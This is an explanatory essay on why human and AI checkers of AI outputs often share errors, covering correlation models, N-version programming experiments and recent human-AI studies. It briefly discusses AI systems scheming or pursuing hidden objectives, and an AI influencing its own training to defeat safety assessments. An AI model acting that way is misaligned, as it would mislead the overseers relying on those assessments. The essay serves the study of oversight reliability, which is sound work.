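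A careful check reveals a lot about whether an output is correct. The checker in the first section missed one in ten of the AI's errors and raised no false alarms. If the AI is right 90% of the time, there are 0.47 bits of uncertainty about whether an output is correct before she checks it. Her verdict removes 0.39 bits of that on average, even if she doesn't edit the output. The person who approves everything unread removes no uncertainty.

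The check is valuable because the checker could have reached a different verdict. Her 0.39 bits would have no value for the organisation's decision if it would publish the report whatever she concluded and do nothing else with her verdict. Readers can't tell from an unchanged text that she checked the report or how often she misses errors, so they need to be told both.

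## Why adding the two judgements fails when errors are correlated

Suppose an AI system is right 90% of the time, and an AI checker and a person both check its outputs. Each passes every right output and 10% of the wrong ones, so a pass from either has a likelihood ratio of 10. The additive model adds the bits from the two checks, which means multiplying their likelihood ratios, so it gives an output that passes both odds of 9 × 10 × 10, or 900 to 1, of being right.

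This assumes that the two checkers' misses are unrelated, so that both miss only 10% of 10%, or 1%, of wrong outputs. If each has a miss rate of m and their misses have a correlation of φ, the share that both miss is

m² + φ × m(1 − m)

With φ = 0.4, this is 1% + 0.4 × 9%, or 4.6%.

| | Unrelated misses | φ = 0.4 |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong outputs that both miss | 1% | 4.6% |
| Person's miss rate on errors the AI checker missed | 10% | 46% |
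| Likelihood ratio of the second pass | 10 | 2.2 |
| Bits from the second pass | 3.3 | 1.1 |
| Odds after two passes | 900 to 1 | 196 to 1 |

The person still misses only 10% of errors overall, but she misses 46% of those the AI checker missed. Using the additive model, the user from the first section, who needed odds of 500 to 1, would accept the output, even though the true odds are less than half of that.

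The additive model's error grows as the checkers get better. If each misses only 1% of errors and φ is still 0.4, they jointly miss about 0.41%, which is 41 times the 0.01% that independence predicts. When the two miss rates are equal, the second checker misses at least a share φ of the errors the first missed. Her approval can therefore multiply the odds that an output is correct by at most 1/φ, or 2.5 here, however accurate the checkers are.

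### Where the correlation comes from

Several situations would produce the numbers in the table. One is that both checkers rely on the same evidence. Suppose 4.3% of errors leave no trace in the document both checkers read, and each checker independently overlooks 6% of the other errors. Each then misses 10% of all errors, and both miss the same 4.6%.

Shared training or reference material has the same effect even if the checkers read different documents. A person may have learned a rule from a textbook that was also in the AI checker's training data. If the rule is wrong, both checkers will pass outputs that follow it.

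The person may also see the AI checker's verdict first. Suppose she misses only 6% of errors when she looks for herself, but accepts without looking 43% of the outputs that the AI checker has passed. She again misses 10% of errors overall, and 46% of those that the AI checker missed.

Finally, some errors may be hard for everyone to see, even if the checkers have nothing in common.

### Cases that are hard for everyone

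Eckhardt and Lee (1985), in *A Theoretical Basis for the Analysis of Redundant Software*, worked this out for N-version programming. In this method, several programmers separately write a program for the same task, and a computer runs all the versions and takes the majority answer. Engineers hoped the versions would fail independently, as separate pieces of hardware often do.

The argument applies equally to checkers. Let θ(x) be the probability that a randomly chosen checker misses error x. If two checkers work separately, the probability that both miss x is θ(x)². The share of all errors that both miss is the average of θ(x)² over the errors. The variance of any quantity is the average of its square minus the square of its average, so

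share that both miss = (average miss rate)² + variance of θ across errors

The first term is what we would expect if misses were independent. The variance is never negative, and it is zero only if every error is equally hard to catch. So even checkers who judge each error independently miss the same errors more often than we would expect from their miss rates alone.

Suppose one error in ten is hard. Each checker misses 67% of the hard errors and 3.7% of the others, which comes to 10% overall. The variance of the miss rate across errors is 0.036, so both checkers miss the same 4.6% of errors (0.01 + 0.036). This is a fourth way to get the table's figures.

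Correlation weakens a majority vote even more. If three such checkers voted and their misses were independent, the majority would miss 2.8% of errors. Because their misses are correlated, it misses 7.8%, not much better than a single checker's 10%. On the hard errors, which most checkers miss, voting raises the miss rate from 67% to 74%.

Eckhardt and Lee assumed that all the programmers came from one population, but a person and an AI checker may find different errors hard. By the same derivation, the probability that both miss an error is then the product of their average miss rates plus the covariance between their miss rates across errors. If the errors that are hard for the person are mostly easy for the AI, the covariance is negative, and both miss the same error less often than they would if their misses were independent.

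### An experiment with 27 programs

Knight and Leveson (1986), in *An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multi-Version Programming*, tested whether separately written programs fail independently. Students at two American universities wrote 27 programs from the same specification. Each program had to decide from radar data whether to launch an interceptor against a possible missile. The researchers told the students not to discuss the project with each other, but let them consult any reference books, because competing companies might also use the same books. Before the main experiment, each program had to pass 200 random tests, which differed between programs so that they wouldn't remove the same faults from all of them.

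Knight and Leveson then ran the programs on a million random inputs and compared the results with those of another program that had already gone through several million tests. Six of the 27 student programs never failed, and 23 gave correct results on more than 99.9% of inputs. Yet on some inputs eight programs failed at once. If the programs had failed independently, the probability of this happening in a million inputs would have been less than one in a billion, even if every program had the highest failure rate that these figures allow.

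Their statistical test rejected independence at the 99% confidence level. The conclusion, as quoted on the engineer Jack Ganssle's blog, applies only to the particular problem the students worked on. The students gave surprisingly similar answers when asked which parts were hardest, which fits Eckhardt and Lee's explanation. But some may also have used the same books, and the experiment can't separate the two causes.

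Supporters of N-version programming had argued that two programs could test each other, and that nobody would need to work out the correct answer where the programs agreed. Knight and Leveson point out that this procedure can't detect errors that the programs share. An organisation that checks only the cases where its staff and its AI disagree will also miss the errors they share.

Interest in the method is growing again because language models have made extra versions cheap to produce, according to Shape of Code's *Reliability via N-version programming?* (2026). Versions written by one model all draw on the same training data, so they probably have more in common than the students' programs did.

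### The limit on adding checkers

Adding more checkers helps less when their errors are correlated. Clemen and Winkler (1985) showed in *Limits for the Precision and Value of Information from Dependent Sources* that a group of dependent sources is worth only as much as a smaller group of independent ones.

Suppose k equally good judges each estimate a number, such as next year's sales. Their errors have variance σ², and any two judges' errors have correlation ρ. As with clustered errors in a sample, the variance of their average is (σ²/k) × [1 + (k − 1)ρ]. The average of n independent judges would have variance σ²/n. Setting the two equal gives the number of independent judges that the group is worth:

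n = k / [1 + (k − 1)ρ]

As k grows, n approaches 1/ρ but never exceeds it.

| Judges | Worth, if ρ = 0.1 | Worth, if ρ = 0.4 |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1.8 | 1.4 |
| 5 | 3.6 | 1.9 |
| 10 | 5.3 | 2.2 |
| 100 | 9.2 | 2.5 |
| No limit | 10 | 2.5 |

Averaging can reduce error only up to a limit, because each judge's error has a part that all the judges share, with variance ρσ², and a part of her own, with variance (1 − ρ)σ². Averaging cancels out the individual parts but leaves the shared part unchanged.

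Repeating a check reduces random error but not systematic error, because the systematic error recurs each time. A reviewer who misreads a figure because she is tired may read it correctly the next day, but if she believes an outdated rule, she will apply it every time. Likewise, running the same AI checker ten times averages out the randomness in its answers, but not a mistake it makes consistently.

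For pass-or-fail checks, the benefit of adding checkers depends on why they miss the same errors. Suppose ten checkers all pass an output, each misses 10% of errors, and φ is 0.4 for every pair. If the misses are correlated because 4.3% of errors leave no trace in the document, the odds that the output is correct are only about 210 to 1, barely better than with two checkers. If they are correlated because a tenth of errors are hard, the odds are about 5,000 to 1, because at least one of the ten will probably catch even a hard error. The additive model gives 90 billion to 1 in both cases. Eckhardt and Lee doubted that a single correlation coefficient could capture how versions fail together, and this example supports them.

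### When correlation helps

A second check is more valuable than the additive model predicts when the two checkers' misses are negatively correlated. Suppose half of all errors are wrong figures and half are wrong citations. The AI checker misses 20% of the wrong citations and no wrong figures, while the person misses 20% of the wrong figures and no wrong citations. Each misses 10% of all errors, and the correlation between their misses is only −0.11, but they never miss the same error, so an output that passes both checks is certain to be right.

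Donahue, Chouldechova and Kenthapadi (2022), in *Human-Algorithm Collaboration*, give an example in which a human and an algorithm are each better on different cases. The human's average loss is 0.75 and the algorithm's is 0.50. On half the cases, the human loses 1.15 and the algorithm 0.20, and on the other half, the human loses 0.35 and the algorithm 0.80. Someone who gives three-quarters of the weight to the better judge on each half has an average loss of 0.45, less than either judge alone. If the human's losses were instead 1 and 0.5, and the algorithm's 0.35 and 0.65, the averages would be unchanged, but the same weighting would give a loss of 0.53, which is worse than using the algorithm alone. With these losses, giving the worse judge 90% of the weight on each half would raise the average loss to 0.79, which is worse than either judge alone.

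Positive correlation can also help when one judge is much more precise than the other. Suppose one judge's estimates have a standard error of 1 and the other's have a standard error of 2. If their errors are independent, the best combination of the two estimates has an error variance of 0.80. At a correlation of 0.5, the variance is 1, so the second judge adds nothing. But at a correlation of 0.9, the variance falls to 0.54, because the second judge's errors are roughly larger versions of the first's, and the gap between their estimates shows which way the first is wrong.

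To use this, an organisation has to give the second judge a negative weight, here −0.57, and be sure of the correlation. If the errors were actually independent, the same weights would give a variance of 3.8, nearly four times that of the first judge alone. Few organisations will know the correlation well enough to take this risk.

Correlated false alarms can also save work. If each checker rejects 10% of correct outputs and an output must pass both, independent checkers reject 19% of correct outputs, while checkers whose false alarms are correlated at φ = 0.4 reject 15.4%.

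### Counting the same evidence twice

Correlation reduces what a second judgement adds, and a person who overlooks it can end up worse off than if she had never seen the AI's answer. Amin and colleagues show how this happens in a model where the evidence about an unknown number consists of many small, equally informative cues. The overlap coefficient λ is the share of the AI's cues that the person already has.

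In the model, the strength of evidence is its precision, which is one divided by the error variance. The precisions of independent sources add, and the expected loss (average squared error) of the best estimate is one divided by their sum. Suppose the precision is 1 for what everyone knows beforehand, 4 for the person's evidence and 2 for the AI's. If λ = 0.9, the person might have 40 cues and the AI 20, of which 18 are also hers. Without the AI, her expected loss is 1/(1 + 4), or 0.200.

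Now she sees the AI's estimate and treats it as independent of her own, a mistake called correlation neglect that economists have documented in experiments. She weights the three sources in proportion to their precisions and believes that her total precision is 7, for an expected loss of 1/7, or 0.143. The true loss is

1/T + 2λτ_A/T²

where T is the total precision she believes she has, and τ_A is the AI's precision. The second term is there because her errors and the AI's partly coincide instead of cancelling out. Here the loss is 0.143 + 0.073, or 0.216. The AI's answer has made her less accurate and more confident.

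Someone who knew the overlap could give the AI's estimate a much smaller weight and reduce the loss to 0.199. With less overlap, the AI helps even a person who ignores it:

| Overlap λ | Loss with ideal use | Loss with correlation neglect |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.143 | 0.143 |
| 0.5 | 0.179 | 0.184 |
| 0.7 | 0.191 | 0.200 |
| 0.9 | 0.199 | 0.216 |

In general, an AI's estimate harms someone who neglects correlation if λ is above one-half and the AI's precision is below (τ_0 + τ_H)(2λ − 1), where τ_0 and τ_H are the precisions of the prior and the person's evidence. With an overlap of λ = 0.9, this threshold is 4, the same as the precision of her own evidence. Any AI precise enough to help her would therefore be more accurate without her input, so she should work alone if the AI's precision is below 4 and leave the decision to the AI if it is above 4.

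A better AI's judgements don't necessarily overlap less with people's. Amin and colleagues show that if an AI improves by drawing more cues at random from the same pool, λ stays about the same. λ changes if the AI gains access to a new kind of evidence, or if people change what they look at.

### Distrust can offset double-counting

Amin and several colleagues later extended the model to yes-or-no questions in *AI-Assisted Classification under Correlation Neglect and Trust* (Kong, Lyu and colleagues, 2026). In this version, each judge's evidence is a log-likelihood ratio, and the person multiplies the AI's ratio by a number β that represents her trust in the AI. A person who neglects correlation adds the result to her own ratio and answers yes if the total is positive.

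Suppose she is right 92.1% of the time alone, the AI is right 84.1% of the time, and λ is again 0.9. If she trusts the AI fully (β = 1), her accuracy falls to 91.5%. If she gives its evidence a quarter of the weight (β = 0.25), her accuracy rises slightly to 92.2%, because her distrust offsets the double-counting even though she doesn't know about the overlap. More generally, a weak AI can harm her only if λ is above 1 − β/2, a threshold that rises as she trusts the AI less.

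The same distrust is harmful when the AI is strong. Kong and colleagues estimated both quantities from records of people answering multiple-choice questions with help from one of two AI models. The overlap was only 7% for one model and 13% for the other, and people gave the AI's evidence about a quarter of the weight it deserved. The data also ruled out the possibility that people ignored the overlap completely. Double-counting was therefore probably a minor problem here, where the AI mostly knew things that people did not. The overlap could be much larger when an expert checks an AI in her own field.

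### When nobody knows how good the AI is

A person can easily find out how often an AI agrees with her by asking it many questions, but finding out how often it is right may take years of experiments. If they often agree, both may be accurate, or they may be making the same mistakes.

Byun and Wilder (2026), in *Robust Human-AI Complementarity under Uncertainty*, work out when such a person can be sure of benefiting from the AI's answers. Suppose she estimates a number, and her estimates are well calibrated and explain a share R² of the variation in the truth. Let s be the covariance between the AI's answers and the truth, and c the covariance between her errors and the AI's. She first removes from the AI's answer everything she could have predicted from her own. The covariance between the remainder and the truth is

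(1 − R²) × s − c

If this is positive, she can improve her estimate by moving it slightly in the direction of the remainder. If it is negative, she should move it the other way. If she knows s and c, she therefore benefits in either case, unless the two terms exactly cancel. If she doesn't know them, she needs to be sure of the sign. Byun and Wilder prove that for squared error, a gain is guaranteed exactly when the largest c she considers possible is less than (1 − R²) times the smallest s. If c is zero or negative, the AI's answers only need to be at least somewhat correlated with the truth.

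The condition allows less correlation when the person is more expert. Suppose the truth has a variance of 1 and s is at least 0.5. If the person's estimates explain half of the variation in the truth, c must be below 0.25. If they explain 80% of it, c must be below 0.1.

The theorem is about guarantees, so AI advice may still help on average when the condition fails. But it gives an expert a reason to ignore an AI that often agrees with her and has no track record. In the forecasting data Byun and Wilder examined, the errors of people and AI models were positively correlated, which is the harder case.

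### Safety assessments built from related findings

The same problem arises when people combine research findings. *Automated Alignment Is Harder Than You Think* (2026), by Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues at the UK AI Security Institute, considers a future in which AI systems do much of the research on whether their successors are safe. It describes ten hypothetical papers, each providing evidence that a new AI system is not scheming (pursuing a hidden objective). If all ten rest on the same assumption about how AI systems behave, treating them as independent would make the system look much safer than it is.

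An example with invented numbers shows how large the effect can be. Suppose a safe system always produces a reassuring result. An unsafe system does so half the time if the shared assumption is right, and always if it is wrong. There is a 10% chance that the assumption is wrong. An unsafe system then produces any given reassuring result with a probability of 0.9 × 0.5 + 0.1, or 55%, so one paper reporting such a result has a likelihood ratio of 1.8 in favour of safety. If the papers were independent, ten of them would have a combined likelihood ratio of about 395. But because they share the assumption, an unsafe system produces all ten results with a probability of 0.9 × 0.5¹⁰ + 0.1, or 10.1%, and the true ratio is 9.9. For someone who started at even odds, the probability that the system is unsafe is then 9%, not the 0.25% that independence would imply. One good test of the assumption could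 change that probability, but a thousand more papers that rely on the same assumption would hardly affect it.

Bowkis and colleagues list three sources of such correlation. AIs doing research may share weights and training data, the people who review their work may share biases, and the papers may share methods and assumptions. The last two also affect research by humans. They argue that errors will be more correlated in research by AIs, partly because there will be so much of it, but they don't measure the correlation.

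Comparing papers two at a time may not reveal that their errors are dependent. Suppose three tests each miss half of all errors, and every pair jointly misses a quarter, as we would expect if the tests were independent. All three together could still miss a quarter instead of an eighth, if the third test misses an error exactly when the first two both catch it or both miss it. The dependence can also change suddenly. If a new AI system learns to influence its own training, all the papers that assumed this was impossible become unreliable at the same time.

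An assessor could rely on a few key papers, which would make the dependence easier to understand. But the conclusion would then depend on whoever chose the papers, possibly another AI system.

### Judging first and using separate evidence

The simplest remedy is often for the person to record her judgement before she sees the AI's. How much this helps depends on the cause of the correlation. In the version of the two-check example where she accepts 43% of the AI checker's passes without looking, judging first cuts her miss rate to 6% and makes her misses independent of the AI checker's. Together they then miss 0.6% of errors, and two passes give odds of 1,500 to 1 that the output is correct. If the correlation comes from missing evidence or hard cases instead, judging first doesn't help, and the odds stay at 196 to 1. Judging first also takes more of her time, because she has to examine the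 outputs she would otherwise have accepted unread, and it means she can't use the AI's verdict to decide where to look.

Giving the two checkers different evidence helps when both are missing the same information. The person could rerun an analysis while the AI checker reads the analysis log, though the rerun may take her hours instead of minutes. Amin and colleagues suggest training AI systems to predict what people miss rather than what people already know.

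A simpler version is for the AI to list its evidence. In the example with 40 and 20 cues, a person who saw the AI's two new cues separately could reduce her loss to 0.192, compared with 0.199 from ideal use of the AI's overall estimate. She also wouldn't need to know how much their cues overlapped.

Asking an AI to think differently from people seems to be an unreliable way to stop it from making the same mistakes. Byun and Wilder tried prompts that told AI models to be contrarian, correct likely human errors or rely on different information. Only one of 12 combinations of prompt and task turned a positive correlation between errors into a negative one.

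### Modelling the dependence

If the correlation can't be removed, the calculation can include it. *Every pooling rule has its world* (Tammet, Järv and Draheim, 2026) shows which formula suits which kind of dependence. Suppose the AI checker and the person each start from odds of 9 to 1 and report 90 to 1. Multiplying the reports gives 8,100 to 1, which counts the starting odds twice. Dividing by 9 gives 900 to 1, the right answer if the checks are independent. If both reports repeat the same evidence, the right answer is their geometric mean, 90 to 1. With φ = 0.4, it is 196 to 1, which corresponds to counting about two-thirds of the bits of evidence from each check.

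When arguments share a premise, Tammet and colleagues count it only once. Suppose two arguments for a conclusion both need a premise that is 90% likely to be true, and each also needs a premise of its own that is 80% likely. Each argument then has a 72% chance of holding. If the arguments were independent, the chance that at least one holds would be 92%. Because they share a premise, the chance is 86%, and adding more arguments from the same premise could not raise it above 90%. Bowkis and colleagues mention a related technique for safety assessments, Bayesian belief networks. These map how pieces of evidence depend on each other, but they can only include the dependencies that someone has noticed.

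Measuring the dependence takes a lot of data, because the relevant cases are the errors that both checkers miss. Suppose an AI is wrong 10% of the time, and an organisation tests its checkers on 100 known errors and both miss five of them. The true share could be from about 1.6% to 11%, so the odds that an output is correct after both checkers pass it could be from about 80 to 1 to 550 to 1. Finding 100 naturally occurring errors would mean examining about 1,000 outputs, and whoever examines them must not share the checkers' blind spots. The organisation may also have to repeat the test whenever it changes its AI checker.

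### Checks that stay informative whatever came before

Multiplying miss rates gives the correct combined miss rate if each one is the rate for errors that got past all the earlier checks. In the two-check example, these rates are 10% and 46%, and their product is 4.6%. An organisation doesn't need to know the correlation if it has an upper limit on each check's miss rate that holds whatever happened in the earlier checks.

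*Human–LLM Deliberation as Interactive Proof* (Zhang, Foster and Sedoc, 2026) describes a procedure built on such limits. A person questions an AI system about a claim, and each answer leads to a check. If a check fails, she rejects the claim. If it passes, she divides a running total, which starts at 1, by the limit on the check's miss rate. She accepts the claim once the total reaches 1/δ. For a false claim, the expected total never grows, so the probability that it ever reaches 1/δ is at most δ, even if the AI adapts its answers to her questions. The proof doesn't assume that the checks are independent.

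Choosing checks at random is one way to get such a limit. In the paper's example, an AI claims that a conference schedule has no conflicts, and an organiser checks one of the J requirements, chosen at random each time. If any requirement fails, she has at least a 1/J chance of checking one that fails, whatever the AI has said. She can also ask about entries that look suspicious, as long as she keeps making random checks with a known probability.

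In this example, however, she would need 59 random checks to bring δ down to 5%, which is more work than checking all 20 requirements. The procedure works much better when each check has a good chance of exposing a false claim. For instance, to check the product of two large matrices, she can multiply both sides by a random list of zeros and ones and compare the results. A wrong product passes each check at most half the time, so its chance of passing five checks is at most about 3%.

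Zhang and colleagues also allow for human mistakes. If the person carries out each matrix check correctly at least 95% of the time, each check's maximum miss rate rises from 50% to 52.5%, and a wrong product passes five checks at most 4% of the time. But the person may also reject a correct product by mistake at each check. Even if the AI always responds adequately, a correct product is guaranteed only a 77% chance of passing all five checks, or 60% for ten checks.

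The 95% must also hold whatever has happened before, including any mistakes the person has already made. This is plausible if the mistakes are occasional slips. But a person who has misunderstood the procedure may get every check wrong in the same way, and then the guarantee no longer applies.

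## How often people and AI systems make the same mistakes

The two-check example assumed a correlation of 0.4 between a person's misses and an AI checker's. Researchers have measured this kind of correlation by giving people and AI systems the same questions and comparing their errors. Their results range from about 0.2 to almost 1, partly because they asked different kinds of questions and counted errors differently.

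### People and AI on the same 3,957 questions

Shi and colleagues collected 35,613 judgements from 416 online raters on 3,957 questions from eight datasets. Many of the questions resemble AI oversight work, such as deciding whether an AI's message was deceptive, whether a household robot should refuse a task, or which of two replies a user had preferred. Three people answered each question without help, and their most common answer counted as the human answer. The main AI model was Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.6.

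| Share of all questions | AI right | AI wrong | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| People right | 49.8% | 12.7% | 62.5% |
| People wrong | 15.5% | 22.0% | 37.5% |
| Total | 65.3% | 34.7% | 100% |

People and Sonnet were both wrong on 22% of the questions, compared with the 13% expected if their errors had been unrelated. The correlation between their errors was 0.41 on the questions set aside for testing. People were right on 76% of the questions that Sonnet got right, but only 37% of those it got wrong.

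Someone who always knew whether to pick Sonnet's answer or people's would be right 78.0% of the time, compared with 65.3% for Sonnet alone. Much of this gain could be luck, though Shi and colleagues consider it a large opportunity. On yes-or-no questions, a coin toss gives the right answer to about half of the questions the AI gets wrong. For the questions about which reply a user preferred, a perfect chooser would be right 70.4% of the time when choosing between Sonnet and people, and 76.7% when choosing between Sonnet and a coin. For the questions about deception, the figures are 61.5% with people and 73.3% with a coin.

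The 78.0% is more meaningful for questions that people can't answer by guessing. On one dataset, which asks for facts that take several web searches to find, people corrected about half of Sonnet's errors.

Some of the other corrections may not require a person. In one group of household-robot tasks, people correctly refused 48 unsafe tasks that Sonnet accepted, while Sonnet correctly refused only two that people accepted. But Sonnet also correctly accepted 15 safe tasks that people refused, and people correctly accepted only one that Sonnet refused. People were more willing to refuse, so telling Sonnet to be stricter might have caught many of the same unsafe tasks. In another dataset, each item lists four statements about a culture, and usually exactly one is true. When Sonnet marked several as true, people were right in 96 of the 119 cases where only one side was right. When Sonnet marked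 exactly one, it was right in 133 of the 153 cases where only one side was right. Telling Sonnet that usually exactly one statement is true might have prevented many of its errors.

The researchers chose datasets on which both people and AI make mistakes. The AI model they used for screening had to score below 70%, so they rejected a test of finding backdoors in code, on which it scored 95.8%. People could have corrected at most 4.2% of the answers on that test, so the 12.7% doesn't apply to work in which the AI is usually right. The raters also weren't experts, and individuals did worse than groups of three. On the questions about cultures, individuals were right 60% of the time and groups 71%.

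### What happened when the AI helped

Other groups of raters answered the same questions with one of two kinds of help. In the first, Sonnet listed up to three possible answers in random order, with a short reason for each. In the second, Google's Gemini 3 Flash split the question into parts, answered the parts it was confident about and left the rest to the rater. Shi and colleagues compared each group's answers with those of the model that had helped it.

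| | Candidate answers from Sonnet | Subtasks from Gemini |
|---|---|---|
| Overall accuracy, without and with help | 62.5% and 61.7% | 62.5% and 64.5% |
| Change in accuracy where the AI was right | +7.3 points | +11.5 points |
| Correction rate, without and with help | 36.7% and 20.6% | 36.2% and 21.8% |

Overall accuracy changed by at most two points, but the correction rate fell by about 40%. An organisation that wants people to catch Sonnet's mistakes would have received corrections on about 7% of all questions instead of 12.7%.

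In the deception questions, when Sonnet's favourite answer was wrong but another answer on its list was right, only 11% of the raters who picked from the list chose the right one. They couldn't see which answer Sonnet favoured, so its reasons probably persuaded them. In one case, a trading agent bought shares after a tip from an insider and mentioned the tip in its report to its manager. All three unassisted raters correctly said the report wasn't deceptive, while all three who saw Sonnet's list said it was, though they were less confident on average.

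Gemini was supposed to leave the hard parts to people, but it filled in 96% of the subtasks on the questions about cultures, so raters mostly reviewed its answers.

The comparison is observational because the researchers ran the three conditions as separate studies and have no record of assigning people to them at random. The assisted raters may therefore have differed from the others in skill or effort. On two datasets, the model whose errors the researchers counted could search the web but the version that helped the raters could not, so raters sometimes saw advice that differed from the answer they were compared with. The correction rate fell by 15 points under both methods, which is still hard to dismiss, but only a randomised experiment can show that the help caused the fall.

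Such comparisons are also easy to get wrong. Initially, some of the unassisted groups had about seven raters per question, while the assisted groups had about three. Larger groups vote more accurately, so this made unassisted people look better than they were. On the questions about cultures, the software that processed the answers also dropped 26% of the unassisted ones without warning because of their formatting, but almost none from the group that Gemini helped. Shi and colleagues corrected both problems.

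### Choosing between the two answers

To benefit from people's corrections, an organisation needs a rule for when to use the human answer. Shi and colleagues tested several rules based on confidence, such as using the human answer when the AI's confidence falls below a threshold. They tested these rules on 260 combinations of dataset, confidence measure, method of adjusting confidence, and human-AI pair. Even when they picked the best rule for each combination after seeing the test results, average accuracy was 0.3 percentage points lower than that of the human or the AI alone, whichever was more accurate.

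This comparison is demanding because the better source is known only in hindsight. Across all the test questions, a simple rule was 67.9% accurate, compared with 67.0% for Sonnet alone and 79.1% for a perfect chooser. The rule compared three people's answers with five of Sonnet's and used whichever set was more consistent.

The rules did poorly because confidence is a weak guide to who is right. If we pick one of Sonnet's right answers and one of its wrong answers at random, its stated confidence is higher for the right one 73% of the time. For agreement among the three people, the figure is 64%. On unsafe household tasks, Sonnet often gave the same wrong answer all five times, and the simple rule kept Sonnet's answer when both sides were unanimous. This blocked 39 corrections by people. A more complex rule used the people's answers on 83 more questions, which corrected 17 of Sonnet's errors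 and introduced 16 new ones.

Choosing between people and an AI based on the question, instead of the confidence scores, didn't help much either. Another AI model made the choice using a description of the kinds of question on which people had done better in an earlier study. Averaged across datasets, the resulting answers were about one point less accurate than the first AI's answers alone, a difference that could be chance. Where people outperform an AI seems to depend heavily on the task, so an organisation would need records from its own work to find out where that happens.

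### Telling real photographs from fakes

*Can You Trust What You See?* (Tan, Cinar and Benyekhlef, 2026) tested people and four AI models on photographs like those submitted in consumer disputes, such as a cracked screen or spoiled food. The images were 200 real photographs and 1,200 fakes made by six image generators. Each of 136 people without special training judged 20 images, and each model judged all 1,400.

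People and the models had difficulty with nearly the same image generators. Both did best on images from Qwen-Image-Plus, where people caught 93% of fakes and the models 98%, and worst on those from Gemini-3-Pro-Image, where people caught 49% and the models 6%. The correlation between people's errors and a model's was between 0.26 and 0.34, compared with 0.66 to 0.84 between two models' errors. Tan and colleagues' conclusion that human and AI errors are largely uncorrelated is therefore too strong.

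These differences between generators could account for much of the correlation. Even if the errors of people and Gemini 3 Flash were unrelated within each generator's images, the published detection rates would imply a correlation of about 0.23 between them on the fakes. Someone who knew which generator had made an image could allow for these differences, but a court usually doesn't know.

However, the study had only about one human judgement per fake, and random variation in single judgements lowers the correlation. Suppose half the fakes are easy and half are hard. A model catches all the easy ones and none of the hard ones, while people catch 80% of the easy ones and 50% of the hard ones. People and the model then find the same images hard, but the correlation between one person's errors and the model's is only 0.31. A correlation of about 0.3 with single judgements therefore doesn't show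 that people and AI find different things difficult.

Pooling easy and hard generators also affects the comparison among models. All four models missed the same 38.8% of the fakes. Tan and colleagues compare this with the 9.9% they would expect if four models with the average detection rate made errors independently. But if the models' errors were independent only within each generator's images, all four would still miss about 29% of the fakes together. About two-thirds of the gap therefore comes from some generators being harder than others, and the rest comes from the models missing the same images from the same generator.

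People corrected the models' majority verdict on 18.8% of the images, and both were wrong on 15.2%. People therefore corrected 55% of the models' errors, a much higher rate than in the data of Shi and colleagues. But the four models never called a real photograph fake, so all their errors were missed fakes, and anyone who says "fake" more often will correct many of those. People said "fake" for 49% of the images from the hardest generator, where correction was most needed, and for 36% of the real photographs. Their verdict of "fake" therefore distinguished these generated images from real photographs with a likelihood ratio of only about 1.35, or 0.4 bits.

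### Forecasting the same events

The correlations between forecasting errors are the highest and the hardest to interpret. A forecaster's error is usually the difference between her forecast and the outcome, which counts as 1 if the event happens and 0 if it doesn't. Two people forecasting the same event are measured against the same outcome, so their errors can be correlated even if the people have nothing else in common.

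Suppose two forecasters know nothing about a set of questions, half of which turn out to be yes. Each picks numbers at random around 50%, with a standard deviation of 15 percentage points. The outcome has a variance of 0.25 and each person's random choices have a variance of 0.15², or 0.0225, so the correlation between their errors is

0.25 / (0.25 + 0.0225) = 0.92

If two uninformed forecasters both always answered 50%, the correlation between their errors would be exactly 1. Calculating the correlation separately for questions that turned out yes and questions that turned out no avoids this problem. For two uninformed forecasters who pick at random, the correlation would then be zero.

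*The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026) compares forecasts by GPT-4o, Claude and Gemini on 568 questions. It reports an average correlation of 0.77 between two models' errors, compared with typical values of 0.1 to 0.3 among human forecasters, and concludes that asking all three models is only slightly more informative than asking one. This may be true, but the correlation isn't good evidence for it, because the errors of two forecasters who know nothing can easily be more correlated than that. A fair comparison with people would need their errors on the same questions.

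Byun and Wilder found a correlation of 0.963 between the errors of human experts and those of GPT-5 on 181 questions from ForecastBench, a forecasting test that includes prediction markets and economic data. The average squared error was 0.514 for the experts and 0.451 for GPT-5, both much worse than the 0.25 they would have scored by always answering 50%. When Byun and Wilder told GPT-5 to give an unreasonable forecast in the opposite direction from typical forecasters, its error fell to 0.216, which would be very strange if the original forecasts were any good. Something may be wrong with how the data match forecasts to outcomes, and the 0.963 shouldn't be used as an estimate of how often experts and AI make the same mistakes.

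The second dataset is more plausible. People and GPT-5-mini predicted the effects that researchers had found in 43 social science experiments, and the correlation between their errors was 0.216. If each experiment supplied one data point, the true value could be anywhere from about −0.09 to 0.48.

The instructions meant to lower the correlation had very different effects. On ForecastBench, asking GPT-5 to predict the human error and correct for it raised the correlation to 0.995, and withholding background information left it at 0.967. The contrarian instruction lowered it to 0.498. On the social science experiments, the same instruction lowered the correlation from 0.216 to −0.338. The model's own squared error rose by 23%, but its predictions became more useful when combined with people's. Combining its original predictions with people's gave an error about 3% lower than that of people's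 recalibrated predictions alone, while combining the contrarian ones gave an error about 6% lower.

A combination that works for one topic may not work for another. Byun and Wilder fitted a formula for combining the two predictions, using the studies from all topics but one, and tested it on the remaining topic. For studies of framing, the formula did about as well as one fitted on that topic. For studies of attitudes to immigration, its squared error was six times as high.

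### Can a second AI replace the person?

A second AI is a much cheaper checker than a person, but in the study by Shi and colleagues it corrected fewer of the first AI's errors. People corrected 37% of Sonnet's errors and Gemini corrected 24%, although their accuracy on the test questions was almost equal, at 64.6% for people and 64.9% for Gemini. The correlation between Sonnet's and Gemini's errors was 0.60, compared with 0.41 between people's errors and those of either model. An organisation that could afford to have Gemini check every question, but people only half of them, would still catch more errors with Gemini.

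In *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025) studied more than 350 models to see how often two models choose the same wrong answer when both are wrong. On multiple-choice questions with three wrong options, pairs of models did so 60% of the time, compared with 33% expected by chance. On a second set of questions, usually with nine wrong options, they did so 42% of the time, compared with 13% expected by chance.

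Random picking is a weak baseline because question writers include wrong options meant to be tempting. People might choose the same ones, but Kim and colleagues didn't test people on these questions. Their comparisons between models are more informative. Models from the same company agreed more often, but so did more accurate models, even across companies and designs. Google's text-unicorn and Writer's palmyra-x-v3 gave the same answer on 99.9% of the questions that both got wrong, although the researchers knew of no public connection between the two models.

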